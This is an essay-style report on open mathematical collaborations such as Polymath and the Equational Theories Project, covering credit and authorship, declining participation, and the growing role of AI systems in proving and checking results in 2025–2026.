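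Maynard hadn't realized how public the discussion was either, and he thinks this helped. He posted several half-formed ideas, some of them "rather stupid in hindsight". He believes others were useful, probably more so than polished versions would have been a few days later. Gowers's rules asked for this kind of comment, but people who still need a job have the most to lose from posting a foolish one.

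### Thirty-four names and a contributions file

The organisers of the Equational Theories Project credited contributors by their real names. The paper by Bolan and colleagues lists 34 authors alphabetically, so Tao, who launched the project, comes thirtieth. Matthew Bolan comes first, so short citations use his name for the whole group.

Contributors again chose their own category. In *Writing the paper* (Tao, 2025), a public discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Tao invited people to register as participants or coauthors by submitting a list of their contributions. They submitted these lists as they submitted proofs, by proposing a change to the project's shared files, so others could see and question each entry. The resulting file became the main record of who had done what, and Tao shortened the corresponding section of the paper. More than fifty people contributed, so some did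 not become authors.

Tao suggested sending the paper to the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, a new journal that suited the subject. Shreyas Srinivas, another contributor, replied that an established journal would do more for most junior academics' careers. When participants debated the paper's title, Alex Meiburg said that the mathematical results were unlikely to interest an especially broad audience and that the way the group had worked might be the most intriguing part. If he is right, a junior author may have to persuade a mathematics department to value a paper mainly for its methods of collaboration.

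Suppose 50 people contribute to a project and five of them do most of the work. If all 50 sign the paper, the other 45 have a good reason to join the next project, but a committee can't tell from the paper whether a candidate was one of the five. If only the five sign, their names are strong evidence of merit, but the other 45 get little credit for their time.

Large physics collaborations have generally chosen broad authorship. In his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris quotes a 1988 policy for a particle detector at Stanford that made every physicist in the collaboration an author of every physics paper. The first paper was also to include the engineers. To find out what a colleague did on such a paper, physicists have to ask someone who was there.

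Narrow authorship requires someone to judge which contributions were large enough, and small ones can be important. Pace Nielsen woke up one morning and realised that a construction the Polymath8 group was attempting would contradict a known limit on sieve methods. He said so in a comment, and the experts then wrote some formal mathematics about it. A rule based on hours or pages would have missed his contribution.

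A contributions file lets a group list many authors and still record what each of them did, but it helps a job candidate only if the hiring committee reads it. An open alignment collaboration could keep a similar file with little effort. Organisers of alignment work have also used prizes, but a prize is a different kind of credit from authorship, and a young researcher may need authorship more. The points about adopting the file and about what young researchers need are inferences from mathematics.

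### When the contributor is an AI system

An AI system doesn't need tenure, so the dispute over its credit is mainly about whose name belongs on the paper and the reputation of the company that built it. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI has published a paper under its company name and Anthropic has listed its model Claude as an author.

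The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had 4,445 signatories by late November and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Its sixteen authors include Michael Barany and Ursula Martin, who had both studied Polymath projects. They argue that mathematicians judge one another on merit, and that this works only if specific authors take both credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. They add that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and that AI may "obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor" behind a result.

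The argument from past labour is the weaker of the two, because every mathematician relies on earlier work and usually acknowledges it with a citation. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes this point in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), saying he would not list the mathematicians whose papers were in a model's training data as authors even if he could.

OpenAI was the only author named on its May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Fortnow, the company's Sébastien Bubeck called the result an achievement of all of OpenAI and objected to singling out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof at the end of the process. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released that August, OpenAI also argues that claiming human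 authorship of a proof that a system generated entirely by itself would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is.

Bubeck's reason is compatible with naming people. Fortnow compares the paper to the one that confirmed the Higgs boson, which gives "ATLAS Collaboration" as its author and lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes in a journal. The argument about honesty is stronger, but it supports naming the model at least as well as naming the company.

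Anthropic does name the model. A reader of Fortnow's blog noted that the company had soon posted its own disproof of the unit distance conjecture with Claude as the author. People at the company have also described joint work in other ways. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, announcing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude".

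Fortnow offers a thought experiment that makes the human-only rule look awkward. A professor writes a paper by email with a student, and each contributes about half. The professor then learns that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow thinks the student should no longer be an author, but that it would feel strange for the professor to be the sole author. The professor can take responsibility for the whole paper but did only about half the work.

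The Leiden Declaration partly deals with this by asking authors to disclose in a separate section which tools they used. Its supporters and opponents could therefore agree on a public record of what the AI did and still disagree about the byline. Harris, who helped write the Declaration, says in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that its position on authorship is political and doesn't follow from some universal concept of an author. That seems right, because people who want mathematics to remain a human profession have a reason to keep models off the byline even when a model found the proof.

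### Who answers for errors

Most publishers already have a rule about AI authorship. Fortnow cites the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reaches the same conclusion on moral grounds and says that scientists who use such agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the research.

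Under the human-only rule, readers know whom to ask, but the rule is harder to satisfy when the proof is enormous. The Association for Computing Machinery, a publisher of computer science research whose criteria Harris quotes, requires every author to take full responsibility for all of a paper's content. Wouter Castryck was uneasy about being a coauthor of 163 pages he hadn't fully understood, and Alpöge's proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. A person who signs such a proof can answer for the theorem's statement and for having run the proof checker properly, but can hardly answer for each step.

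A company can answer for errors too. OpenAI says it takes responsibility for the correctness of its proofs, and it can publish corrections long after the people involved have left. But no individual's reputation suffers if a proof is wrong. The Leiden Declaration holds human authors responsible for citations as well as correctness. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, complains that OpenAI's ten results were poorly cited and describes trying to raise this with the company. Fortnow suggests naming a corresponding author, which would give readers like Miller someone to write to.

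It is harder to settle where an idea came from without a public record of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* then reported a dispute over whether OpenAI's models could have used data from two mathematicians working on a similar breakthrough. In a Polymath project, anyone could have checked the dated comments.

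If a model is the only author, nobody on the byline can answer for the paper. One reader of Harris's post argues that holding software accountable is pointless because it makes no difference to the software, and that a company that wants credit for its system's successes should accept liability for the failures. Another would allow a model as coauthor if the human authors take responsibility for everything. The second proposal keeps the byline accurate about who did the work and gives readers a person to ask, but it excludes papers with no human author.

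Publishers don't yet accept this compromise. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe a physics paper from February 2026 that lists Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, because the preprint server arXiv does not accept language models as authors.

D.H.J. Polymath, a collective pseudonym, couldn't answer for errors, but journals could accept it because there were people behind it. The Association for Computing Machinery would probably not accept it, since its rules permit individual pseudonyms but no collective authors, which also excludes "OpenAI" as an author.

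Responsibility probably matters more in alignment research than in mathematics, though this is an inference. A wrong theorem about prime gaps harms few people, but a developer may rely on a safety result when deciding whether to release a model. Few safety results come with a proof that a computer can check, so the people who sign them bear more responsibility for errors.

### What remains for a committee to judge

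Even a byline with only human names may be a poor guide to who had the idea. Scientific American reports that two groups submitted papers on the same day proving the same result in quantum cryptography. Both papers listed only human authors, but both groups credited the core ideas to the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that people judging a paper give no credit for anything standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. They might still credit choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the result. This would help a committee compare the two groups, but the standard rises with every new model. The proposal would also remove much of the reward for the tasks through which outsiders have joined open projects. Sutherland and Castryck came to Polymath8 to search for narrow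 tuples by computer, and Pace Nielsen spent much of his time writing and debugging code.

Students have reason to worry about who gets the credit. When undergraduates at Caltech planned a contest in which teams would use AI to attack open problems, several thousand people signed a protest letter. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports their fear that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". The organisers and critics later agreed to have teams look for new proofs of old results, and some would then spend two months writing up their work with mentors.

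In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up their "ownership culture" of priority and publication lists. They want committees to give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, instead of deciding on papers alone. That could favour people like Pace Nielsen, whose comments show how he thinks as well as what he proved. But a committee would have to read the comments and find some way to tell whether the candidate wrote them without a model's help.

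## Who takes part and why participation falls

Most people who posted in a Polymath project wrote only a few comments, and a small core did most of the work. This concentration is different from participation decay, which is a fall in the number and activity of contributors over time. Either can occur without the other. For example, if the same ten people write most of the comments every week for a year, the work is concentrated but participation isn't decaying.

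Decay can also happen on two scales. People may leave a project while it is running, or fewer people may join the next one.

### How few people do most of the work

For *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues collected the posts from five Polymath projects that had led to peer-reviewed papers.

| Project | Posts | Contributors | Posts per contributor | First and last post |
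|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | 1,867 | 118 | 16 | February to July 2009 |
| Polymath4 | 545 | 63 | 9 | July 2009 to July 2010 |
| Polymath5 | 2,586 | 107 | 24 | December 2009 to September 2012 |
| Polymath8 | 3,363 | 199 | 17 | June 2013 to August 2014 |
| Polymath15 | 1,021 | 57 | 18 | January 2018 to April 2019 |

In four of the five projects, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active fifth wrote that share. For Polymath8, the shares work out to an average of about 135 posts for each of the top twenty people and fewer than four for each of the other 179. Tao similarly recalls in Polymath that the project had perhaps a dozen or two active participants, while many more people followed it online.

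The size of a project depends heavily on who counts as a participant. In Polymath1, 118 people posted something, but Pease and colleagues put the number of active participants below fifty. After seven weeks, the project's timeline credited 23 people with notable mathematical contributions, according to Nielsen's *The Polymath project* (2009). Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors and ended up with "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

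Nielsen thought these numbers looked better beside other open projects of the same age. Six months after Linus Torvalds announced the Linux operating system, 196 people were on its activists' mailing list, and most were only watching. Contributions to online collaborations are also usually concentrated among a few people, though Kloumann and colleagues found more concentration in the Polymath research projects than in the Olympiad ones.

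If alignment projects had the same proportions, which is only an inference, an organiser who wanted ten steady contributors would need about a hundred people to try the project. The number could easily be higher, because Gargiulo and colleagues studied only projects that led to a publication.

### Where the influential ideas came from

People who write the most posts don't necessarily supply the most useful ideas. To study this, Gargiulo and colleagues compiled 25,035 mathematical terms from the titles of Wikipedia pages and from phrases in the discussions such as "theorem of" followed by a name, then recorded which terms appeared in each post. A post scored high for innovation if it had little in common with earlier posts, especially recent ones, but a lot in common with later ones. For example, the first post to mention Bessel functions would score high if the next fifty comments were about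 them.

They called the top quarter of posts innovative. By chance, a group that wrote 400 posts would be expected to have 100 innovative ones, so they compared each group's actual number with the expected number. In Polymath1, 4 and 8, the most active contributors introduced more influential new concepts than expected. In Polymath15 the next most active group did, and in Polymath5 the periphery did.

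This measure tracks vocabulary, so it doesn't distinguish good ideas from popular ones. A suggestion that draws fifty comments about why it fails scores as well as one that leads to a proof, and a crucial deduction written in familiar terms scores badly. Peripheral participants got their best scores in a project that stalled. Perhaps outsiders' terms spread there because participants were trying one approach after another.

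Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, tied the importance of comments more closely to the proof, though only for Polymath1. According to Pease and colleagues, Cranshaw and Kittur started from the milestones on the project's official timeline and counted a comment as important if it was a milestone, contributed to one, triggered many other comments or usefully linked other people's contributions. Some participants made very few comments but very important ones. Seniority, which Cranshaw and Kittur estimated from citation counts, did not correlate with how much people contributed or how important their contributions were.

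An organiser who kept only the most active tenth of participants would lose some of the important contributions, and probably couldn't tell beforehand who would make them.

### Whether a crowd makes each person more productive

Gargiulo and colleagues also examined whether people post more when others are active. They compared the daily number of posts with the number of people posting, using seven-day averages of both. The number of posts grew roughly as the number of people to the power 1.46, so doubling the number of people went with about 2.75 times as many posts, or 38 percent more per person. The exponents for the separate projects ranged from 1.22 in Polymath4 to 1.65 in Polymath8.

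They conclude that occasional contributors make the most active members more productive, because those members wrote more on days when more occasional contributors took part. This makes it unlikely that the pattern arises only because people who always post a lot show up on busy days.

But an exciting day may bring in more people and also give each of them more to say. Suppose that on a quiet day ten people write two posts each, making 20. The next day somebody finds a promising lemma, and twenty people write four posts each, making 80. Twice as many people have written four times as many posts, which gives an exponent of 2, even though everyone was responding to the lemma and would have posted just as much without the others. Daily counts can't distinguish this from people posting more because others are there. Exciting days happen on every blog, so they could also explain why Gargiulo and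 colleagues found the pattern on blogs with quite different comment systems, which they took as a sign that it is intrinsic to collaborative science.

The replies don't settle whether the periphery boosted the core either. Gargiulo and colleagues compared the real discussions with 100 simulated ones in which each person was, on average, as active as in reality but replied at random. Core members replied to one another more in the real discussions than in the simulations, and so did peripheral contributors. Any boost the periphery gave the core was therefore probably indirect. Core members may have got ideas from peripheral contributors' comments without answering them, but the two groups may also have been active on the same days because they were reacting to the same news.

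A better test would check whether the core participants posted more on days when other people arrived for a reason unrelated to the mathematics, such as a newspaper article.

Even if the effect on posts is real, it might not speed up the research. Polymath5 had the most posts per contributor of the five projects and did not prove its conjecture. More posts also take more time to read. If twice as many people each read 2.75 times as many posts, total reading rises 5.5-fold.

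### Leaders and late arrivals

Cranshaw and Kittur identified the leaders of Polymath1 as those who summarised progress, publicly judged which earlier comments mattered, suggested where the discussion should go next, and contributed a lot to the proof. By these measures, Gowers, Tao and perhaps a third participant were leaders. Cranshaw and Kittur's conclusion that leadership helped the project succeed is plausible, but they had no comparable project without leaders. Their reasoning is also partly circular, because they counted contributions to the proof when deciding who was a leader. Pease and colleagues also wanted a better justification for the measure.

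The leaders' presence seems to have limited how many discussions could run at once. Tao's numerical work and Gowers's search for a proof ran in parallel without trouble, but attempts to hold several discussions at once within either effort mostly failed, apart from a reading group Tao set up for background material.

The core contributors to Polymath1 joined very early. Cranshaw and Kittur suspected that the technical discussion soon became too hard for newcomers to join, and described three obstacles: working out what to read, finding something to do, and learning the background. But the people most interested in Gowers's experiment were probably already reading his blog, so they might have joined first even if joining later had been easy.

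In Polymath8, several people became important contributors after the start. Philippe Michel joined in the middle of June, with colleagues who had already worked out an improvement to the Type III estimates. Pace Nielsen participated only a little until the second phase, when Maynard sent him some of his original code. Nielsen says this finally led him to participate fully. Michel's group had a result and Nielsen had a working program to start from, so each had a way around at least one of the three obstacles.

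Other followers never had such an opening. Andrew Gibson, the undergraduate who compared the project to a spectator sport, studied the background with classmates in a weekly seminar. He suspected that many students elsewhere were doing the same and, like him, kept quiet because they had nothing to contribute. Counts of posts leave out these interested readers.

### How activity falls during a project

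Activity fell even in the projects that succeeded. Nielsen's count for Polymath1's first week averages a little over 40 substantive comments a day. He and Gowers later gave a total for all 37 days, which implies only about 17 a day over the remaining 30 days if both counts used the same standard. The participants still found their proof during those 30 days.

Polymath8 fell from its peak of about fifty comments a day to about twenty by the end of June 2013, less than four weeks after its official launch. A drop in comments exaggerates the loss of people, because those who remain also post less. Gargiulo and colleagues found that Polymath8's daily comments scaled with the number of active people to the power of 1.65, so a 60 percent drop in comments would correspond to only about 43 percent fewer people active each day. Participants had also automated several steps by then, so part of the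 drop came from comments that were no longer needed.

Discussions can speed up in bursts while the project as a whole winds down. This may explain the apparently contrary finding by Kloumann and colleagues that comments were speeding up on average in every Polymath project they examined. They calculated the acceleration at each comment, so thirty comments on one busy afternoon probably count for much more in the average than a silent month.

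Other projects stalled before reaching their aim. Polymath7 did so even though the polymath blog had announced, about nine days after the first proposal, that the project had "taken off". Polymath recalls that several projects began with about as much activity as Polymath1, then ran into obstacles that seemed impossible to overcome as attention fell "below critical mass". Below that point there are presumably too few people for anyone to count on a useful reply, so each departure gives the others another reason to leave. But people may also have left because they were stuck. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know whether participants ran out of ideas before or after their numbers fell.

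This is clearer in the Equational Theories Project, because participants always knew how many questions were left. According to Hartnett, 238 remained after a month, 138 in late November 2024, about 30 at the start of 2025, and four at the end of March. On these figures, participants settled about a hundred questions a month until the new year, then only 26 in the next three months. Many people drifted away when so few questions were left. Tao, who had posted updates almost daily, cut back to one every few weeks.

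The effort to formalize the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture ended differently. As it neared completion, Tao wrote that there might be a temporary surplus of volunteers and offered one more small task, which Kim Morrison reported finishing 46 minutes later. This project also had very little work left, but the remaining pieces were easy enough to do, and the whole effort took about three weeks.

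### From one project to the next

The numbered Polymath projects stopped abruptly. Three began in 2017, as many as in the first year, and two more followed by April 2018, but the Polymath wiki lists none after that. Its editors later added a collection of COVID-19 datasets to the page, so they hadn't simply abandoned it.

The number of contributors didn't decline steadily either. Polymath4 opened about three weeks after the last post in Polymath1 and attracted about half as many people. But Polymath5 had nearly as many as Polymath1, and Polymath8 had by far the most contributors, more than four years after the series began. Polymath15 had the fewest. Five projects are too few to establish a trend, especially since all five were relatively successful.

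Open collaboration continued in other forms, such as the Equational Theories Project, which began six years after the last numbered Polymath project. Counting only Polymath projects would make it look as if mathematicians had stopped working this way.

CrowdMath, the programme for high-school students and undergraduates, has a longer unbroken record. Muckatira and colleagues identified more completed results from its first two years than from the next eight combined. They found 26 from 2016 and 59 from 2017, then between 6 and 21 a year from 2018 to 2022, and 2, 5 and 7 in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

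These figures are counts of results, so they don't necessarily mean that fewer people took part. The organisers set new problems each year, and some years' problems may have been harder. Almost half of the results involved a single post, so losing one or two prolific students could have made a large difference to the count.

### Which explanations fit

Participation may fall for several reasons. Within a project, the best supported explanation is that the easy gains run out. Wouter Castryck felt lucky to have joined Polymath8 while there was "still some low-hanging fruit", and the Equational Theories Project lost people as its questions became fewer and harder. Those two changes happened together, so we can't be sure which drove people away. The Freiman-Ruzsa project had more volunteers than it needed, which suggests that difficulty mattered more than the number of questions, but its volunteers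 had also had much less time to get tired.

The difficulty of catching up explains why few newcomers replace those who leave, but not why people who have followed everything from the first day leave. Every post has a name and a date, so a researcher could use the existing records to compare how quickly early and later participants left. If the early participants left as quickly as the later ones, the difficulty of catching up was probably not the main problem.

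Leaders' fatigue is harder to separate from the other causes of falling participation. Tao posted updates on the Equational Theories Project less often as participants left, and either change could have caused the other. In Polymath8, the participants' enthusiasm helped keep Tao going, drawing him into the second phase despite his doubts.

Leaders' decisions may explain more about why the numbered series stopped. Gowers and Tao had started most of the early projects. Hartnett reports that Tao gradually concluded that the Polymath model was not as efficient as he wanted, because a moderator had to check everything. He came to think it needed computer verification, which was impractical in the 2010s. This would explain both the gap after 2018 and the return of large projects once Lean was easier to use, but it is one organiser's view, and other people were free to start projects.

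Weak career rewards can hardly explain why Polymath8's comments fell by more than half within a month, because the rewards didn't change then. They might explain why so few people joined, or why people who had taken part once didn't do so again. But the amount of other work people were putting off did change. Andrew Sutherland spent most of the summer of 2013 on Polymath8 and delayed other projects, which he could do because his collaborators were supportive. Gergely Harcos began following it when he wanted a break from his main research, after learning that his grant applications had failed. Few people can stay in such a position for long. Harcos saw the freedom to join for a while and then leave as an advantage, so some of the apparent decline may just be people leaving as they had intended.

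Novelty probably helped at the beginning. In Inverse, Aniket Kittur calls Polymath "a bit of a perfect storm" because it came when people were experimenting with new ways of collaborating online. But Polymath8 was much larger than Polymath1, which suggests that novelty wasn't the main attraction. A well-known leader isn't enough to explain turnout either, since Tao ran both Polymath8 and Polymath15, and Polymath8 attracted more than three times as many people. The fame of its problem, prime gaps, and the frequent improvements to the bound probably explain much of the difference. Still, a leader's name helps. When Tao reflected on the lessons of the Freiman-Ruzsa project, Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative behind Lean's main mathematical library, pointed out that the project's high profile had brought it a lot of help.

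The choice of goal also causes some of the decline in participation. A group that sets out to prove one theorem has much less to do once it succeeds, whereas the developers of an operating system always have more to improve. Nielsen noted in March 2009 that long-lived open-source projects sometimes start with a narrow aim and then broaden it, which lets the community keep growing. He thought it would be hard to broaden Polymath1's goals without losing its sharp focus on a problem.

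Mathematicians have recently gained a new reason not to take part. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising directions. In 2009, Gowers had expected the opposite, that the fear of being beaten to an idea would make people post it sooner. The new risk is too recent to explain why the Polymath series stopped in 2018.

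## What AI systems do in collaborative mathematics

When the Equational Theories Project began in 2024, its participants had little reason to fear that an AI system would prove a result before they did. Some hoped that language models would write many of the proofs. Bolan and colleagues report that automated theorem provers were much better at this, and that participants largely stopped using publicly available language models for proofs.

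### Provers and language models in 2024 and 2025

An automated theorem prover searches for a proof by fixed logical methods. Given one law to assume and another to prove, it substitutes expressions and combines equations until it succeeds or runs out of time. This suited the project well because every true implication has a proof by substitution. However, translating a prover's output into Lean was sometimes difficult.

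Language models mostly helped with code. They wrote early versions of the tools for visualising the map of implications, and they completed lines of Lean as people formalized arguments already worked out on paper. ChatGPT also made one mathematical contribution by guessing a complete set of rewriting rules for the law E3523, *x* ⋄ *y* = *x* ⋄ ((*y* ⋄ *y*) ⋄ *z*). Such rules reduce every expression to a standard form, so two expressions are equal under the law exactly when their standard forms match. After verifying the guess, participants could determine which laws E3523 implies. For most of the difficult implications, though, the models made no useful suggestions beyond what people could already propose.

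Participants also trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another. It was right 99.7 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for always answering "no". Even a version trained on a thousandth of the pairs was right 92.2 percent of the time. But the first network still got about 66,000 pairs wrong, and it produced no proofs that would show which ones.

The provers' speed may have kept people from finding more interesting proofs of their own. Once a program has settled an implication, people have less reason to look for an argument that explains it. For example, the law *x* = (*y* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ ((*x* ⋄ *z*) ⋄ *z*) holds only in a magma with a single element, but every known proof of this was found with a computer's help. Participants reworked one of these proofs into a readable form, but they could hardly have done the same for thousands of others.

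All this describes models available to the public in 2024 and 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the turning point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and mathematicians who had dismissed AI began to experiment with it. In September 2024, Tao had compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Nicholson's *Terence Tao* (2026), an article on OpenAI's own site, reports that by March 2026 he considered current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. That December, AI helped find the finite magma that the Equational Theories Project had been unable to find for two years.

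### A team of agents with one mathematician

On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind released two papers in number theory, 261 pages in all. The longer one is about how badly unique factorisation can fail. Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, but factorisation is not always unique in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. Mathematicians measure the failure with a finite group called the class group, which has one element when factorisation is unique.

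The theorem is about how many elements of this group have the identity as their fifth power. There is always at least one, the identity itself. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average number of such elements, across all the systems built from the square root of a negative number, is exactly 2. This would happen, for instance, if three-quarters of the systems had one such element and the rest had five.

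They made the same prediction for all odd primes. Mathematicians had known the case of 3 since 1971, but for 5 they couldn't even show that the average stayed below some fixed limit. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the best earlier bound, from 2000, allowed the average for systems up to size *X* to grow roughly as the fourth root of *X*. When *X* is a trillion, that root is 1,000.

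The proof came from teams of AI agents running on an internal version of Google's model Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a system called Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. Cogentic also wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems. DeepMind posted the papers before the Lean code, so on 3 December other mathematicians could read the argument but not yet compare the formal statements with the theorems in the papers.

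"Guidance" could mean suggesting a method or simply rejecting bad drafts, so it is hard to tell how much Pagano contributed. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) describes six papers, released by Google a week earlier, that Cogentic produced from the problem statements without a human mathematician's involvement. One gives a method for factoring whole numbers without random choices, with the first unconditional guarantee that the running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

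In Polymath1, people made guesses and others objected to them. AI agents can now do both. Google (2026) describes a framework in which agents collaborate and criticise one another's work for hours or days, and reports that they solved seven open problems this way. So a mathematician who wants many attempts at a well-defined problem no longer has to recruit many people.

### A proof that people then simplified

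People had a larger part in explaining the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a certain kind of logical formula true. With *n* variables, there are 2 to the power *n* combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that the number of steps must also grow exponentially, with every algorithm needing at least 2 to the power *cn* steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

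OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026. Its algorithm replaces the fixed *c* with a quantity that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, roughly in proportion to (log log *n*)/√(log *n*). Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that those problems may still be hard, but researchers need new reasons to think so.

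Anthropic released its own disproof the next day. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled as primarily AI-generated on the preprint site Hexagon, and its level of human understanding is listed as "some parts".

Other people soon began to build on the proof. By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a weaker bound, and Lance Fortnow was recommending that readers start with O'Donnell's. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also gives a faster way to simulate certain machines that can explore many possibilities at once. OpenAI had arranged for Ryan Williams to verify and study the original proof along with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis.

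Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* supplied information that OpenAI's paper did not. Szeider calculated that even the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm offers no speed-up on any input a computer could store. Szeider also confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound.

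These people built on somebody else's breakthrough, much as Polymath8's participants did with Zhang's proof. OpenAI has tried to organise such work. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to understand the new results.

A story in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) shows that someone can check a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began presenting the details to his adviser, Michael Sipser, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof. Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.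 Someone who knows only that Lean has accepted a proof understands even less than Fortnow did, because he had at least read the steps.

### Contests and shared lists

In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis opened the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a contest using the Equational Theories Project's 22 million answers. In the first stage, entrants wrote a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes to help small, cheap language models decide whether one law implies another. Without help, these models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Early cheat sheets raised their accuracy to 55–60 percent. Entrants could practise on 1,200 public problems, 200 of them chosen to be hard, and the organisers tested the entries on private problems.

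The contest puts a number on the quality of an explanation, which normally has no numerical measure, because a better explanation should help a weak model more. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that the cheat sheet contains much insight. The neural network trained on the same map was almost always right but produced no reasons that anyone could read. The 10-kilobyte limit prevents entrants from listing millions of answers, but they may still do well with rules of thumb that explain little.

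In the second stage, entrants had to submit programs that produced a proof or counterexample for Lean to check. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program that solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation but came sixth, so the problems had probably become too easy to separate the best entries. Most of its methods are traditional searches, such as chaining equations together and testing small multiplication tables, so fixed search methods remained useful even after language models had improved. In further tests, the program had limited success with infinite counterexamples, which had also given the project's volunteers the most trouble.

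Shared lists of open problems give people and AI companies a common set of targets. Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website collects questions Paul Erdős posed and records which are still open. Early in 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues) introduced Aletheia, an earlier version of one of the systems Pagano later used. Pagano also worked on that project as a mathematician. DeepMind tried Aletheia on 700 open problems from Bloom's list. Aletheia uses three agents that check one another's work, but The Decoder reports that only 6.5 percent of its answers were useful.

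Somebody had to find those useful answers among the others. Aarhus University distinguishes formal AI systems, whose proofs a compiler checks, from informal ones, which write in ordinary language and need human experts to check them. Aletheia was informal, so experts had to check its answers. A correct answer can also be useless, for example if it exploits careless wording in a question that Erdős meant differently, and a proof assistant would not catch this.

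The models have improved a great deal since then. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026). He wrote that the company's model had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given, which implies that it was given more than 3,700. Aletheia's percentage is a share of answers rather than problems, so the two are not comparable. Even with such a low success rate, a model can produce more theorems in one release than its readers can absorb.

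| Work | Who set the question | Who or what found the answer | Who or what checked it | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Lenstra for the prime 5 | Cohen and Lenstra | AI agents guided by Pagano | Lean, using code the agents wrote | At first, only the agents' papers |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Impagliazzo and Paturi | Models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean, with Szeider checking OpenAI's formal statement | O'Donnell and Kintali, in simpler proofs |
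| Distillation Challenge | Tao and Davis | The earlier project's volunteers and provers | Lean, in the second stage | Entrants, in their cheat sheets |
| Aletheia on the Erdős problems | Erdős | AI agents | Human experts | Anyone interested enough to do so |

People posed the question in all four cases, in three of them years before anyone gave it to an AI system. The explanations varied much more from case to case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was central to its field and attracted several expert readers within two days, but most problems in a release of hundreds are unlikely to get that much attention.

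### The medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI could now solve important open problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

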